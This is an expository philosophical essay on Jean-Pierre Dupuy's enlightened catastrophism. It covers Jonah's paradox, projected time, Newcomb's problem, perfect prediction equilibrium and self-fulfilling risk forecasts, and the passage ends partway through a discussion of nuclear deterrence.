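# Jean-Pierre Dupuy's enlightened catastrophism and the paradox of the prophet of doom

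## The problem: warnings that prevent what they foretell

Enlightened catastrophism (in French *catastrophisme éclairé*, also translated as "enlightened doomsaying") is the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy's proposal for how people should think about disasters that could end or cripple human civilisation. In his 2002 book *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé*, he recommends treating a future catastrophe as real and fixed so that people act to prevent it. Much of the argument over Dupuy concerns whether this is as contradictory as it sounds.

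Dupuy's proposal responds to an old problem: if people believe a warning of catastrophe and act to prevent it, the warning achieves its purpose but the prediction turns out false. Dupuy calls this Jonah's paradox. It is a kind of self-defeating prophecy, a public prediction that leads people to act in ways that stop it from coming true. The opposite is a self-fulfilling prophecy, such as a rumour of a bank failure that ruins the bank by causing depositors to withdraw their money. Dupuy was thinking mainly of nuclear war and environmental collapse, but anyone who warns of an unprecedented disaster faces the same problem, including those who now warn of catastrophe from artificial intelligence.

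In *The Mark of the Sacred*, Dupuy explains that he chose the name for two people, the biblical prophet Jonah and the twentieth-century German philosopher Hans Jonas. Patheos' *The Jonah Paradox* (2015) reproduces the passage.

### Jonah at Nineveh

God sends Jonah to the wicked city of Nineveh, but Jonah boards a ship for Tarshish instead. He reaches Nineveh only after a storm, three days inside a fish and a second order from God. He walks for a day into the city and calls out, in the translation used in the USCCB's *Daily Readings*, "Forty days more and Nineveh shall be destroyed." He attaches no condition. TIPs' *Translation commentary on Jonah 3:4* points out that the Hebrew verb is the one associated with the destruction of Sodom and Gomorrah.

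The people of Nineveh believe Jonah. They fast and put on sackcloth, and their king tells everyone to turn from evil and injustice, on the chance that God may relent. God does relent, and Jonah is so angry that he asks to die.

Jonah says in verse 4:2 that he ran away because he knew God was compassionate and would renounce the punishment. He says nothing there about his own reputation. The idea that he feared being called a false prophet comes from later readers. *The Meaning of the Book of Jonah*, from the Institute for Jewish Ideas and Ideals, traces it to a rabbinic work, *Pirkei de-Rabbi Eliezer*, and says several medieval commentators adopted it from there. Isaac Abarbanel, in the fifteenth century, was unconvinced. He argued that the Ninevites obviously took Jonah for a true prophet, since they repented, and that Jonah never worries about his reputation anywhere in the book.

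The false-prophet reading is the one that suits the paradox. In the passage from *The Mark of the Sacred*, Dupuy's Jonah faces the dilemma of every prophet of doom, who must announce a disaster as inevitable in order to prevent it. The biblical Jonah fits this rather badly, because he has no wish to save Nineveh and is furious when his warning works. God fits it better, if anyone in the story does. Still, the story follows the sequence Dupuy needs. Jonah announces the catastrophe without conditions, the Ninevites believe him and change their conduct, and the catastrophe does not happen.

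According to Deuteronomy 18:22, when a prophet speaks in God's name and the thing does not happen, the message did not come from God. Jonah fails this test, because Nineveh was still standing after the forty days he had given it. In Jeremiah 18:7–10, however, God says that he will relent if he has announced a nation's destruction and it turns from its evil, and that he will also reconsider a promise to build a nation up if it does evil. On this view, every prophecy about a nation is implicitly conditional on how the nation behaves. Maimonides, in the twelfth century, applied this condition only to threats. He held that an unfulfilled threat does not discredit a prophet, since the hearers may have repented, as at Nineveh, but that an unfulfilled promise of good does.

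According to the Institute for Jewish Ideas and Ideals essay, the nineteenth-century commentator Malbim blamed Jonah for not telling Nineveh that repentance could save it. In Malbim's view, Jonah was still rebelling when he walked through the city announcing unconditional doom. But the unconditional warning led Nineveh to repent. Dupuy's whole argument more or less depends on whether a conditional warning would have worked as well.

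### Anders's Noah and Jonas's alarmist

Günther Anders (1902–1992), a German Jewish philosopher who wrote a great deal about the atomic bomb, retold the Flood story with a Noah who wants to be wrong. This Noah is tired of announcing a disaster that never arrives and that nobody takes seriously. One day he puts on sackcloth and ashes, which custom allows only to a man mourning a child or a wife, and goes into town. A crowd gathers and asks who has died. Noah answers that many people have, and that the dead are the people in the crowd. They laugh and ask when it happened, and he answers, "Tomorrow." He tells them that the day after tomorrow the flood will be something that has been, and nobody will be left to remember or to mourn, so he has come to reverse time and mourn tomorrow's dead today. Then he goes home, washes off the ashes and goes to his workshop. That evening a carpenter knocks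 and offers to help him build an ark so that the prophecy "may become false". A roofer joins them later, saying that it is raining over the mountains.

Dupuy says in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future* that Anders told the story more than once. He quotes it from Thierry Simonelli's 2004 French book on Anders, which closely follows the German text in the first chapter of Anders's *Endzeit und Zeitenende* (1972). English readers of Dupuy are therefore reading a story translated from German through French.

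For Dupuy, the parable holds both the prophet's misery and the way out of it. Noah speaks of the flood in the future perfect, as something already over, rather than as a likely event or one his neighbours could avert by mending their ways. But the carpenter proposes an ark, which would not stop the flood. It could only make false Noah's statement that the carpenter is among the dead. Dupuy reads the carpenter's line as though it were about preventing the catastrophe altogether. For nuclear war, that is surely the only success worth having, but in the story the rain has already begun.

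Hans Jonas, a friend of Anders from their student days at Marburg, made the philosophical case for listening to such people in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979, in English 1984). He argued that because modern technology can do vast and lasting harm, those who use it have a duty to work out its consequences in advance. But the complexity that makes foresight a duty also makes it impossible. In a paper given at Stanford in 2005, Dupuy calls this the starting point of Jonas's ethics and an impasse, since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible.

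Jonas avoided this problem with a rule for handling forecasts. A person who faces many possible futures can always pick the mildest forecast, or dismiss them all as uncertain. Gillouard (2020) explains in *L'éthique en temps de catastrophe* that Jonas therefore gave bad forecasts priority over good ones. Under his rule, when the end of humanity is possible, people should decide as if it were certain, even though they know it isn't. A gambler may risk his own money, but Jonas denied that anyone may stake the existence of humanity on a hopeful guess. People lose some progress if they act on a forecast that is too gloomy, but they may lose everything if it is too cheerful. The rule's weakness is that almost anything can be described as possibly fatal, including giving up a technology that might have prevented another disaster, so Jonas needs a threshold of plausibility before the rule can guide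 decisions.

In the same book, he writes that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming" and that it would be "the height of injustice" to mock the alarmists later because things did not turn out so badly. He adds that "to have been wrong may have been their merit."

### Credit for what did not happen

Whether a prophecy was true, whether the warner deserves credit afterwards, and whether anyone believed the warning beforehand are separate questions that are easy to confuse. Jonas concedes that his alarmists were wrong but argues that they still deserve credit. Dupuy adds that the prophet of doom is treated badly whether or not the disaster happens. If it happens, nobody thanks him, and some may accuse him of having caused it. If it doesn't, people laugh at him, and no one considers that his warning may have prevented it.

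When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the warning may have prevented it, or there may never have been any danger. The two cases look the same from outside, which is why Jonas wrote "may" in his sentence.

The Year 2000 computer problem shows how hard it is to tell a warning that worked from a false alarm. Many older programs stored the year as two digits, so 2000 would look like 1900, and in the late 1990s engineers warned of failures in banks, power grids and air traffic control. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs. Commonly quoted estimates start at about $300 billion worldwide, roughly $100 billion of it in the United States. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Programmers took this as proof that the repairs had worked, and sceptics took it as proof that the scare had been a sales pitch. Italy, Russia and South Korea had done much less than the United States or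 Britain, and they also had only minor failures. That counts against the more lurid forecasts and suggests that some of the money was wasted, but it does not show how much, or what would have happened if the United States had done nothing as well. Some of the less prepared countries relied less on computers, many of their systems ran on software that foreign suppliers had already repaired, and they could fix small faults as these turned up.

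Perhaps credit for a warning should not depend on the outcome at all. Two of Dupuy's examples help here, although he uses them for another purpose. In the first, someone bets on the color of a ball drawn from an urn in which two thirds of the balls are black and one third white. Black is the right bet, even if a white ball comes out. In the second, a man drives home drunk, brakes too late and skids across a pedestrian crossing. People judge him very differently depending on whether the crossing was empty or he killed a child, although he did the same thing in both cases. Philosophers call this moral luck, after the work of Bernard Williams. Jonas's complaint is, in effect, that the public judges alarmists like the driver when it should judge them like the gambler. That seems right, but it also means that an alarmist has to show that the evidence was good when he spoke, and the catastrophe's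 failure to arrive doesn't help him show that.

### The conditional answer

The usual reply to Jonah's paradox is that there is no paradox. Suppose an engineer tells a town that its dam will burst unless someone lowers the water. The town lowers the water and the dam holds. This does not refute her, because she only said what would happen if nobody acted. A conditional warning like hers stays true even when it prevents the disaster, since the dam would have burst if the town had left the water alone. Jeremiah's God gives warnings of this kind, and Malbim wanted Jonah to do the same.

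Conditional warnings can still be false. In 1960 the British novelist C. P. Snow called thermonuclear war within the decade a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals. Dupuy, in *The War That Must Not Occur*, takes the story from the economist Thomas Schelling, who told it in his Nobel lecture and added that nobody at the time seemed to find the statement extravagant. The arsenals grew through the 1960s and the war did not come, so Snow was wrong. A conditional warning becomes nearly impossible to check only when people heed it.

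Dupuy accepts this logic. In *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, he gives the example of Bison futé, the French road-traffic service that tells holidaymakers which days and hours will be worst. The service announces what the roads would be like if drivers kept to their plans, in the hope that they will change them. Dupuy sees no logical or metaphysical problem in this, because the forecast describes a possible world that does not become actual. Climate projections work in much the same way. Dupuy cites a range of two to six degrees Celsius for warming by the end of the century, and attributes half of the spread to uncertainty about what people will do to cut emissions.

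But for Dupuy, a traffic service like Bison futé is not a prophet, because a prophet claims to announce the only future there will be. Jonas's prophet can therefore be effective only if he is a false one. He must publicly foretell a future while knowing that it will not happen, because his prophecy will prevent it. Dupuy accepts that people who warn of disasters could logically stop posing as prophets and issue forecasts as Bison futé does, but he objects that such warnings do not get people to act.

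### Knowing without believing

Dupuy holds that people can know the end of the world is coming and still not believe it. Nobody has experienced such an event, whereas drivers who hear about a traffic jam have been in one before.

Dupuy's main example is the philosopher Henri Bergson's recollection of August 1914. Before the war, Bergson wrote, it had seemed to him "at one and the same time as probable and as impossible", and he held this contradictory view until the day it began. When Germany declared war on France, he was shocked, but he also felt a kind of admiration for how easily so enormous an event had become real, "with so little fuss". Dupuy explains this reaction using Bergson's account of art, in which an artist creates the possibility of a work along with the work itself, rather than picking it from a stock of works that were already possible. Dupuy thinks catastrophes, too, become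 possible only by happening. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, people said that the worst horror had now become possible, as if it had not been possible the day before.

This makes prevention difficult, because people must believe a catastrophe is possible before it occurs. If they prevent it, it never comes to seem possible to them, and the effort looks wasted. On this account, the disbelief beforehand and the ingratitude afterwards have the same cause.

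Bergson offers only one man's memory of his own state of mind, published in 1932, eighteen years after the event. Dupuy adds a grimmer case from Primo Levi, who asked why many European Jews refused to believe in industrial extermination even on the railway platform at Auschwitz-Birkenau. Levi answered with a German proverb that says whatever is morally impossible cannot be real. These testimonies show that the state of mind exists, but not that it is the usual reason why societies fail to act.

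Dupuy also relies on what he calls the inverse principle of risk evaluation, which he takes from the English researcher David Fleming. According to this principle, a community's readiness to recognise a risk seems to depend on how far it thinks solutions exist. People look for a remedy before they acknowledge a danger, and if they find none, or only one that would upend their way of life, they do not see the danger. If this is true, showing people the remedy along with the threat would be a more modest cure than a new theory of time. Anders's carpenter, who believes in the flood, already has a plan for a boat when he arrives.

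Dupuy also bases his objection to the precautionary principle on disbelief. The principle holds that a lack of scientific certainty must not delay measures against grave and irreversible damage to the environment. The version he quotes adds that the measures should be proportionate and come at an acceptable cost. He attributes this wording to the Maastricht treaty, but it comes from a French law of 1995. A French government report had distinguished prevention, which deals with known risks, from precaution, which deals with risks that are still conjectural. Dupuy replies that decision theory had removed this distinction decades earlier. In the 1950s the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to assign subjective probabilities where no observed frequencies exist. Once an analyst has done so, conjectural risks can enter the same calculations as known ones, and precaution is reduced to cost-benefit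 analysis.

Dupuy also objects to the assumption that more research would supply the missing certainty. Ecosystems absorb damage without visible signs until they cross a threshold and collapse, so warnings come too late. Technical systems amplify some small accidents early in their history, and nobody can predict which ones. Other events are unpredictable for purely logical reasons. If investors learned for certain that a financial bubble would burst on a given day, they would sell at once, and it would burst today.

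Dupuy's most important charge against the precautionary principle is that it presumes people fail to act because they do not know enough, when the real obstacle is that they cannot believe the worst will happen. He says that before anyone had heard of precaution, governments did not practise prevention either, but waited for the catastrophe. He calls uncertainty "at most an alibi". In *Les rêves de la raison*, Dupuy (2004) recalls that he judged the word "precaution" a lost cause and fell back on "catastrophism", the label that sober advocates of precaution had used to dismiss Jonas's followers as irrational.

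These charges are slightly in tension. Dupuy argues that uncertainty about ecosystems and technology is so deep that no research could remove it, and a few pages later that there is "no uncertainty here, or very little". The two claims are consistent if the general direction is clear and only the date and form of the disaster are unknown, but then much of what governments need to know remains uncertain. A more serious problem is that ignorance and disbelief are not the only possible reasons for inaction. People may fully believe a warning and still do nothing, because acting is expensive and most of the benefit goes to others. Dupuy describes people who have understood the warning and chosen not to act when he writes, in the same paper, that the Americans have no intention of giving up their way of life for the sake of the climate, and are at least frank about it.

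Jonas thought people had a duty to make themselves afraid on behalf of those not yet born, but this remedy looks weak where disbelief is the obstacle. Gillouard sets out Dupuy's reply, which is that people cannot make themselves afraid at will, and will not fear a catastrophe at all while it remains one possibility among several. A conditional warning leaves the catastrophe as only a possibility, because the "unless" that saves the warner from error also allows the listener not to be afraid. Dupuy concludes that people will fear a future catastrophe only if they regard the future as real, and he proposes a conception of time, "projected time", in which they hold the future fixed. But people who are certain that a catastrophe will happen have no reason to try to prevent it.

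## Dupuy's solution, 1989 to 2002: a future held fixed

Dupuy developed projected time in three papers on rational choice, "Common Knowledge, Common Sense" (1989), "Two Temporalities, Two Rationalities" (1992) and "Philosophical Foundations of a New Concept of Equilibrium in the Social Sciences" (2000). They lead to the question of how people should choose when others can foresee what they will do. He did not offer the idea as a cure for disbelief in catastrophe until *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé*. The theory is easier to follow, and works much better, when it is not applied to catastrophe.

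### The tree and the loop

*Living with Uncertainty* (Dupuy and Grinbaum, 2005) includes diagrams of both kinds of time. It shows occurring time as a decision tree, with a line that runs from left to right and forks repeatedly. In occurring time, the past is settled, the future is open, and people act by taking one branch rather than another. The branches they don't take remain things that could have happened.

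Dupuy draws projected time as an ellipse, with the past at the left end and the future at the right. An arrow labeled "causal production" runs along the bottom from past to future, and another labeled "expectation/reaction" runs along the top from future to past. The upper arrow represents people forming an expectation of the future and acting on it now, so nothing physical travels along it.

The loop starts when someone announces what the future will be. People believe the announcement, treat that future as settled and adjust their conduct to it. The loop closes only if their conduct then brings about the announced future. An announcement that meets this condition is a fixed point.

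Suppose a road service announces what share of drivers will set out on Saturday morning, and a high figure puts some of them off. If the service announces 80 percent, only 50 percent go. If it announces 40 percent, drivers expect clear roads and 70 percent go. If it announces 60 percent, 60 percent go. When the service announces a share *x*, the share that goes is 0.9 − 0.5*x*, and the two are equal only when *x* is 0.6. A forecaster in projected time has to find this value.

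Dupuy is not entirely consistent about whether real traffic services do this. He treats Bison futé as a source of conditional forecasts. But in his Stanford paper he lists the next day's traffic, along with election results and inflation, among the futures that experts announce as if they were written in the stars, although everyone knows that people will make them. He calls anyone who looks for the fixed point a prophet, in a purely secular sense. Dupuy and Grinbaum complain that scenario planners treat human decisions as external inputs, when those decisions depend partly on what the planners publish.

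### Causes and counterfactuals

Dupuy's loop requires separating causation from counterfactual dependence. A depends counterfactually on B if A would have been different had B been different, whether or not B causes A. In the ordinary picture the two go together, but in projected time one can hold without the other.

| | Occurring time | Projected time |
|---|---|---|
| Does the present cause the future? | Yes | Yes |
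| If the present had been different, would the future have been different? | Yes | No |
| If the future had been different, would the past have been different? | No | Yes |

Shores (2022), writing in Ankara, gives an everyday example of the last row in *Diabolical Diagramming*. If Shores were in New York now, Shores could not have been in Ankara a second ago, because nobody travels that fast. The earlier location depends counterfactually on the later one, although the later one does not cause it. *Nashian game theory is incompatible with quantum physics* (2021) contains the same idea in a general form, that if someone had chosen differently, a different chain of earlier events would have led to that choice, without anyone changing the past.

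The middle row is harder to accept. Dupuy illustrates it with Oedipus, whose parents try to escape the prophecy that he will kill his father and marry his mother, as Oedipus later does too. Their actions lead to the killing and the marriage, but both would have happened even if they had acted differently. Shores asks the obvious question of whether a different present would not cause a different future. In the myth, fate ensures the same outcome whatever people do, but nothing does this for an economy or a climate.

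On a more modest reading, people only *hold* the future fixed while they deliberate. Players in ordinary game theory similarly hold the other players' strategies fixed to work out their own best reply, which doesn't mean that the other players have no choice. Dupuy's theory of choice seems to need no more than this, but he often claims more. He writes that projected time makes sense only if "the future is not only real but also fixed".

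### Newcomb's problem

In a 1992 paper, Dupuy applied the two kinds of time to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb. A person faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record put the million in the opaque box if and only if he predicted that she would take that box alone. She knows all this.

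| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is that the predictor has already acted, so her choice cannot change the probability *p* that the million is there. On average, taking one box is worth $1,000,000*p* and taking both is worth $1,000,000*p* + $1,000, so taking both is always worth $1,000 more. This reasoning assumes occurring time, in which the past is fixed and the future is open.

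In projected time, the past would have been different if her choice had been different. The predictor will have foreseen whichever choice she makes, so she should take one box, which gets her $1,000,000, rather than both, which gets her $1,000.

*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) traces the dispute to what each side thinks would have happened if they had chosen differently. A two-boxer who goes home with $1,000 thinks she would have had nothing if she had left the transparent box behind, while a one-boxer who goes home with $1 million thinks she would have had only $1,000 if she had taken both. We know from the story that the predictor gets people's actual choices right, but not whether he would also have been right about the choice they did not make.

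Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, distinguishes this argument from evidential decision theory, which also recommends taking one box. An evidential reasoner treats her choice as a sign of what the box contains, so she uses the probability that it is full given that she takes only that box. Fourny instead uses what the box would contain if she took only that box. Both methods give the same figures in this problem.

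Fourny and his colleagues call both choices rational and admit that philosophers have reached no consensus. A two-boxer can reply that the kind of dependence in the Ankara case is real but gives nobody a reason to act, since nobody flies to New York in order to have been nearer to it a moment earlier. A one-boxer can answer that Newcomb's problem is different because the predictor regularly responds to choices, and that she is the one who gets the million. Dupuy's two kinds of time show clearly where the two sides disagree, but I doubt they settle who is right.

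The puzzle also contains only the upper half of Dupuy's loop. The predictor reacts to a choice he foresees, but his reaction does not cause the choice, because the chooser never learns what he foresaw. The loop closes only if the earlier act helps bring about the later one.

### Whatever never happens was impossible

Projected time, unlike a decision tree, has no branches that people could have taken but didn't. Dupuy says that if the future is fixed, any event that belongs to neither the present nor the future is impossible.

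He connects this with the Master Argument of Diodorus Cronus, a Greek logician active around 300 BC. The original proof is lost, but philosophers usually reconstruct it as follows. Suppose there will be no sea battle tomorrow. Then it was already true yesterday that there would be none. Nobody can change the past, so yesterday's truth is now necessary. A battle tomorrow would mean that yesterday's truth was false, which is impossible. Nothing impossible follows from something possible, so the battle is not possible. Diodorus concluded that only what is or will be true is possible.

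Dupuy keeps this conclusion but says he had to find a new solution to the argument. The reason is that Diodorus starts from a past that nothing can alter, whereas in projected time the past would have been different if the future had been different.

Dupuy also makes necessity depend on time. Before a catastrophe happens, it is possible that it will not, but once it happens, it "begins to have always been necessary", and its absence begins to have always been impossible. Shores explains that for Dupuy the truth of a statement about what is possible depends on when someone makes it. A man can truly say on Monday that a flood is avoidable, but once the town is under water on Wednesday, it is true that the flood was never avoidable, even on Monday. Tying each statement to a time removes the formal contradiction, but it makes the word "avoidable" rather useless to someone deciding on Monday what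 to do.

Dupuy denies that this abolishes free will. A person could have acted otherwise, and then the other act would have been the fixed future that people foresaw. But he accepts that it abolishes prevention as people normally understand it. People who lower a reservoir to protect a dam think that the dam could have burst. In projected time, if the dam holds, it could never have burst, so there was nothing to prevent. This is awkward for someone who wants to avert catastrophes, but Dupuy (2021), in *On the Rationality and Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence*, still maintains that the potential and the actual coincide.

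### Useful rather than true

According to Shores, Dupuy justifies this strange view of time by asking only that a metaphysics be consistent and "not true, but useful" for the problem at hand. He compares the choice to one that the mathematician Henri Poincaré described, in which a physicist prefers one geometry to another because it is more convenient.

The comparison with geometry does not quite fit, because a geometry works whether or not anyone believes it. A surveyor can treat the ground as flat without thinking that the earth is. Dupuy's solution requires belief, since his complaint is that people know a catastrophe is coming but do not believe it. Someone who decides to regard the catastrophe as fixed because fearing it would be useful knows that this is her reason, and it is no evidence that the catastrophe is coming. Dupuy objected to Jonas that people cannot make themselves afraid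 at will. If so, it is hard to see why they could more easily change their metaphysics at will.

She might instead persuade other people that the future is fixed while privately regarding the idea as a tool, but then she would be the false prophet that Dupuy found in Jonas. Or people might act *as if* they held the belief. Fourny suggests this for bargaining, where parties who do not think they are predictable can sign a contract to behave as though they were. This would probably work, but the contract, rather than the belief, would then motivate them.

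The difficulty largely disappears when believing a forecast helps make it true, as in Dupuy's favourite example, because a person then has evidence for the forecast as well as a use for it.

### The French Plan

Pierre Massé ran France's planning commission from 1959 to 1966. The Plan gave private firms few orders. Officials brought employers, trade unions and civil servants together to agree on a picture of the economy several years ahead. If they believed this picture, a steelmaker would build a new mill to supply the car factories it showed, and a carmaker would expand because it expected the steel to be there. Dupuy quotes the economist Roger Guesnerie as saying that the planners wanted a picture of the future "sufficiently optimistic to be desirable" and believable enough that people would act on it and so make it come true.

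For Dupuy, the Plan is the best example of foretelling the future in projected time. The loop closes because the announced future leads firms to invest, and their investment produces that future. But the steelmaker only has to expect the carmaker to act on the output figures for 1965. He doesn't have to think they are fate. An ordinary game theorist would say that several futures could have been self-fulfilling and that the Plan helped firms settle on one.

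It is also unclear how much the forecasts contributed to France's fast growth in those years. Italy and West Germany grew fast too, without a comparable plan, and the French state could offer public investment and cheap credit to firms that followed the plan.

### The mathematics of perfect prediction

In his 2000 paper, Dupuy conjectured that players who reason in projected time always have exactly one outcome to reach, and that no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy proved this for a class of games in a 2018 journal article. Their smallest example also contains the half of the loop that is missing from Newcomb's problem.

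Peter moves first. If he refuses to deal with Mary, both get 0. If he trusts her, she can either cooperate, which gives them 1 each, or cheat, which gives her 2 and him −1. The usual way to solve the game is to work backwards from Mary's choice. She prefers 2 to 1, so she would cheat if Peter trusted her. Peter foresees this and refuses, so both get 0, although both would have preferred 1.

Fourny and colleagues ask instead which outcome could still occur if everyone knew it in advance. Suppose everyone foresees Mary cheating. Peter then refuses, because refusing gets him 0 and trusting her would get him −1. But if he refuses, Mary never moves and cannot cheat, so the forecast is false. Fourny and colleagues therefore rule this outcome out. Mary's only remaining option is to cooperate, so Peter chooses between 0 for refusing and 1 for trusting her. He trusts her, and she cooperates. Both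 players foresee this outcome, and their foresight leads them to it. Fourny and colleagues call it the Perfect Prediction Equilibrium.

The weak point is Mary's turn. Peter has already trusted her, she can't undo that, and she still gets 2 for cheating and only 1 for cooperating. Her reason for cooperating is that if she were going to cheat, Peter would have foreseen it and she would not have the choice. This is the one-box argument again, and a two-boxer will reject it. Fourny quotes a maxim of Dupuy's that, roughly, people should never do what others would have made impossible had they foreseen it. This is an attractive account of why honest people keep promises, but Peter still loses if he mistakes a two-boxer for a one-boxer.

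The proof covers finite games without chance events in which players move in turn, know every earlier move and are never indifferent between two outcomes. Everyone also knows that everyone reasons like a one-boxer. Every such game has exactly one Perfect Prediction Equilibrium. The equilibrium is Pareto-optimal, which means that no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. In some games, however, one of the players does worse than under the usual method.

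Results are weaker for games in which players choose at the same time. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Fourny first strikes out the lopsided outcomes, because a player who foresaw a 0 could have secured at least 1 by defecting. Cooperation now yields 2 and defection 1, so he strikes out mutual defection too, and only mutual cooperation remains. He proves that this procedure leaves at most one outcome, and that any such outcome is Pareto-optimal.

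Fourny's procedure sometimes leaves no outcome. Suppose two friends want to meet but prefer different cafés. Each gets 4 for meeting at her own favourite, 3 for meeting at the other's, 2 for sitting alone at her own and 1 for sitting alone at the other's. The procedure first removes the outcomes in which they miss each other, then removes both meetings, because each friend could have held out for her own café. Ordinary game theory counts both meetings as equilibria. So perfect foresight can fail when people want to coordinate but disagree about where.

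These theorems concern perfect predictors who coordinate on an outcome that they are willing to bring about once they foresee it. They do not show that a prophecy of doom can be coherent, and if anything they count against it, because a catastrophe that people would avert on foreseeing it resembles Mary's cheating, which Fourny and his colleagues rule out. If a town foresees that its dam will burst, it lowers the water and the dam holds. But a town that foresees only that the dam will hold does nothing, and the dam bursts. The one forecast that comes true is that the town will lower the water and the dam will hold, which is not a prophecy of doom.

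## Putting the catastrophe into the fixed future, 2002 to 2023

Dupuy admits that the dam is a problem for him. In his 2005 Stanford talk, he said that the catastrophe cannot be the fixed point of the loop, because people who saw it coming would prevent it. He tried reversing Guesnerie's description of the French Plan, so that the prophet of doom seeks a picture of the future repulsive and credible enough to make people block it. He conceded at once that this aim seems self-contradictory. If people avoid a future, it is hard to see how they can have coordinated on it as the one that was coming.

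### Forecasts that survive their own announcement

A forecaster faces the same difficulty as in the dam example if she may say only that there will be a nuclear war this century or that there won't. Announcing war would frighten governments into disarming, and announcing peace would let them blunder into war, so either forecast would prove false. Knowing exactly how governments would react to each doesn't help her, because publishing a forecast changes the outcome it predicts.

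The prophet does better if she can announce a degree of risk. Suppose that when she announces a risk *p*, people react so that the actual risk becomes 0.6/(1 + 1000*p*). These numbers are illustrative and not Dupuy's.

| Announced risk | Actual risk once people have reacted |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 1% | 5.5% |
| 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 0.1% |

Only the announcement of 2.4 percent comes true. She finds it by setting *p* equal to 0.6/(1 + 1000*p*), which gives 1000*p*² + *p* − 0.6 = 0. The only positive solution is 0.024.

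In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts, asked whether publishing a prediction must make it wrong. They showed that at least one prediction remains correct once published if the outcome stays within a bounded range and changes continuously with the announcement. For a single risk, this can be seen on a graph of the actual risk against the announced one, where the two are equal along the diagonal. The curve cannot start below the diagonal, because no risk is less than zero, and it cannot end above it, because no risk is more than 100 percent. If the curve has no breaks, it must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere.

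The actual risk may not change continuously with the announced risk, though. If people ignore any announced risk below 5 percent and put all their effort into prevention at 5 percent or more, the actual risk drops from 60 percent to 0.1 percent at that threshold, and no announcement comes true. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the self-consistent risk will be low.

An exaggerated forecast can also be safer than an honest one. Announcing 60 percent leaves a risk of 0.1 percent, 24 times lower than after the honest announcement. A forecaster who cares more about survival than accuracy will therefore exaggerate, at least until people learn to discount what she says. Jonas's false prophet also exaggerates.

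The forecaster uses ordinary probabilities, so none of this needs a fixed future. An ordinary decision theorist would treat the war as one branch of a decision tree, with a 2.4 percent chance, so it is not obvious what projected time adds.

### An accident of weight ε

In the 2005 talk, Dupuy answers by adding "barring an accident" to the prophet's aim of presenting a picture of the future repulsive and credible enough to make people block it.

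Projected time has no branches, so the catastrophe is either in the future or not, and Dupuy cannot say that it might happen. If it isn't, people have nothing to fear and do nothing, but if it is there without qualification, they prevent it and the loop fails to close. He therefore keeps it in the future with a very small weight, ε. Deterrence, by which he means the effect of the foreseen catastrophe on what people do now, then works with weight 1 − ε, but only because ε is not zero.

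In ordinary probability, the first half of this is a truism, since anything that fails 1 percent of the time succeeds 99 percent of the time. Dupuy says it is not a truism in projected time, because it stops being true when ε is zero. A deterrent that was certain to work would remove the catastrophe from the future, and the fear along with it. He takes this break at zero as a sign that the future is indeterminate. He describes the catastrophe as "inscribed in time, rather like a slip of the pen", and the fixed point as a superposition of two states, as in quantum mechanics, one with the catastrophe and one without.

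In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, Dupuy argues that this is less exotic than it sounds. After a personal tragedy, people often feel that it was bound to happen, even if they did not think so beforehand. Oedipus, for example, meets his father at the crossroads both by chance and by fate. This is a fair description of how people look back on disasters, but a warning has to work before the disaster, when people do not yet feel that it is inevitable.

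The graded forecast has no jump at zero. If the forecaster announces a risk of one in a million, the actual risk is 59.9 percent, because people hardly react to so small a number. Dupuy needs them to react to a vanishing weight, ε, almost as strongly as to near-certainty. To bring the self-consistent risk down to one in a million, the 1000 in the formula would have to be about 600 billion. Some people may react this strongly to the end of humanity, since any chance of it seems too much. But Dupuy's complaint was that people do not believe in catastrophes even when they know they are coming, and such people are unlikely to react strongly to ε.

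He might reply that ε is not a probability, but his texts are inconsistent on this. In the 2005 talk, he repeatedly calls it one, although he compares it to the probabilities of quantum mechanics. In an article from about the same time, Dupuy and Grinbaum write that the weight is "not the objective probability of the catastrophe" and has nothing to do with how often it occurs. In *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (2020), Dupuy says the weight is not a probability because probabilities apply to alternatives, one thing *or* another, while a necessary future holds the catastrophe *and* its absence. In the introduction to *The War That Must Not Occur* (2023), he writes of the degree of a catastrophe's "future necessity" and explains in a note that he chose this unusual phrase to avoid relying on probability.

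The comparison with quantum mechanics doesn't solve Dupuy's problem. Physicists use the weights in a superposition to calculate probabilities, which they then check against how often each result turns up. If ε can be checked this way, it is an ordinary risk; otherwise it measures nothing, and nobody can tell whether a policy has reduced it.

Dupuy and Grinbaum give one practical example. In March 2004 the head of London's police, Sir John Stevens, said that a terrorist attack would inevitably get through and that his job was to make sure it didn't. This makes sense for a police chief, who expects many plots and tries to stop each one. When suicide bombers killed 52 people in London on 7 July 2005, the police could study what had gone wrong. But Dupuy's theory is meant for catastrophes that happen once and may leave nobody to learn from them.

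### Nuclear deterrence and the near misses

Dupuy says nuclear war gave him the template for his theory. Under the doctrine of mutually assured destruction, each of two powers can still destroy the other after suffering a first strike. Each also leaves its own population undefended to assure the other that it will not attack first.

In *On the Rationality and Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence*, Dupuy gives two arguments that threatening retaliation cannot deter a nuclear attack. The first is that the threat is not credible. A president whose country already lies in ruins gains nothing by retaliating and may kill everyone else, so an attacker could bet that he won't. The second is that deterrence needs occasional failures. Criminal law deters people partly because some break it and others see them punished. Nuclear deterrence cannot provide such examples, because the first failure may leave no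 one to learn from it.

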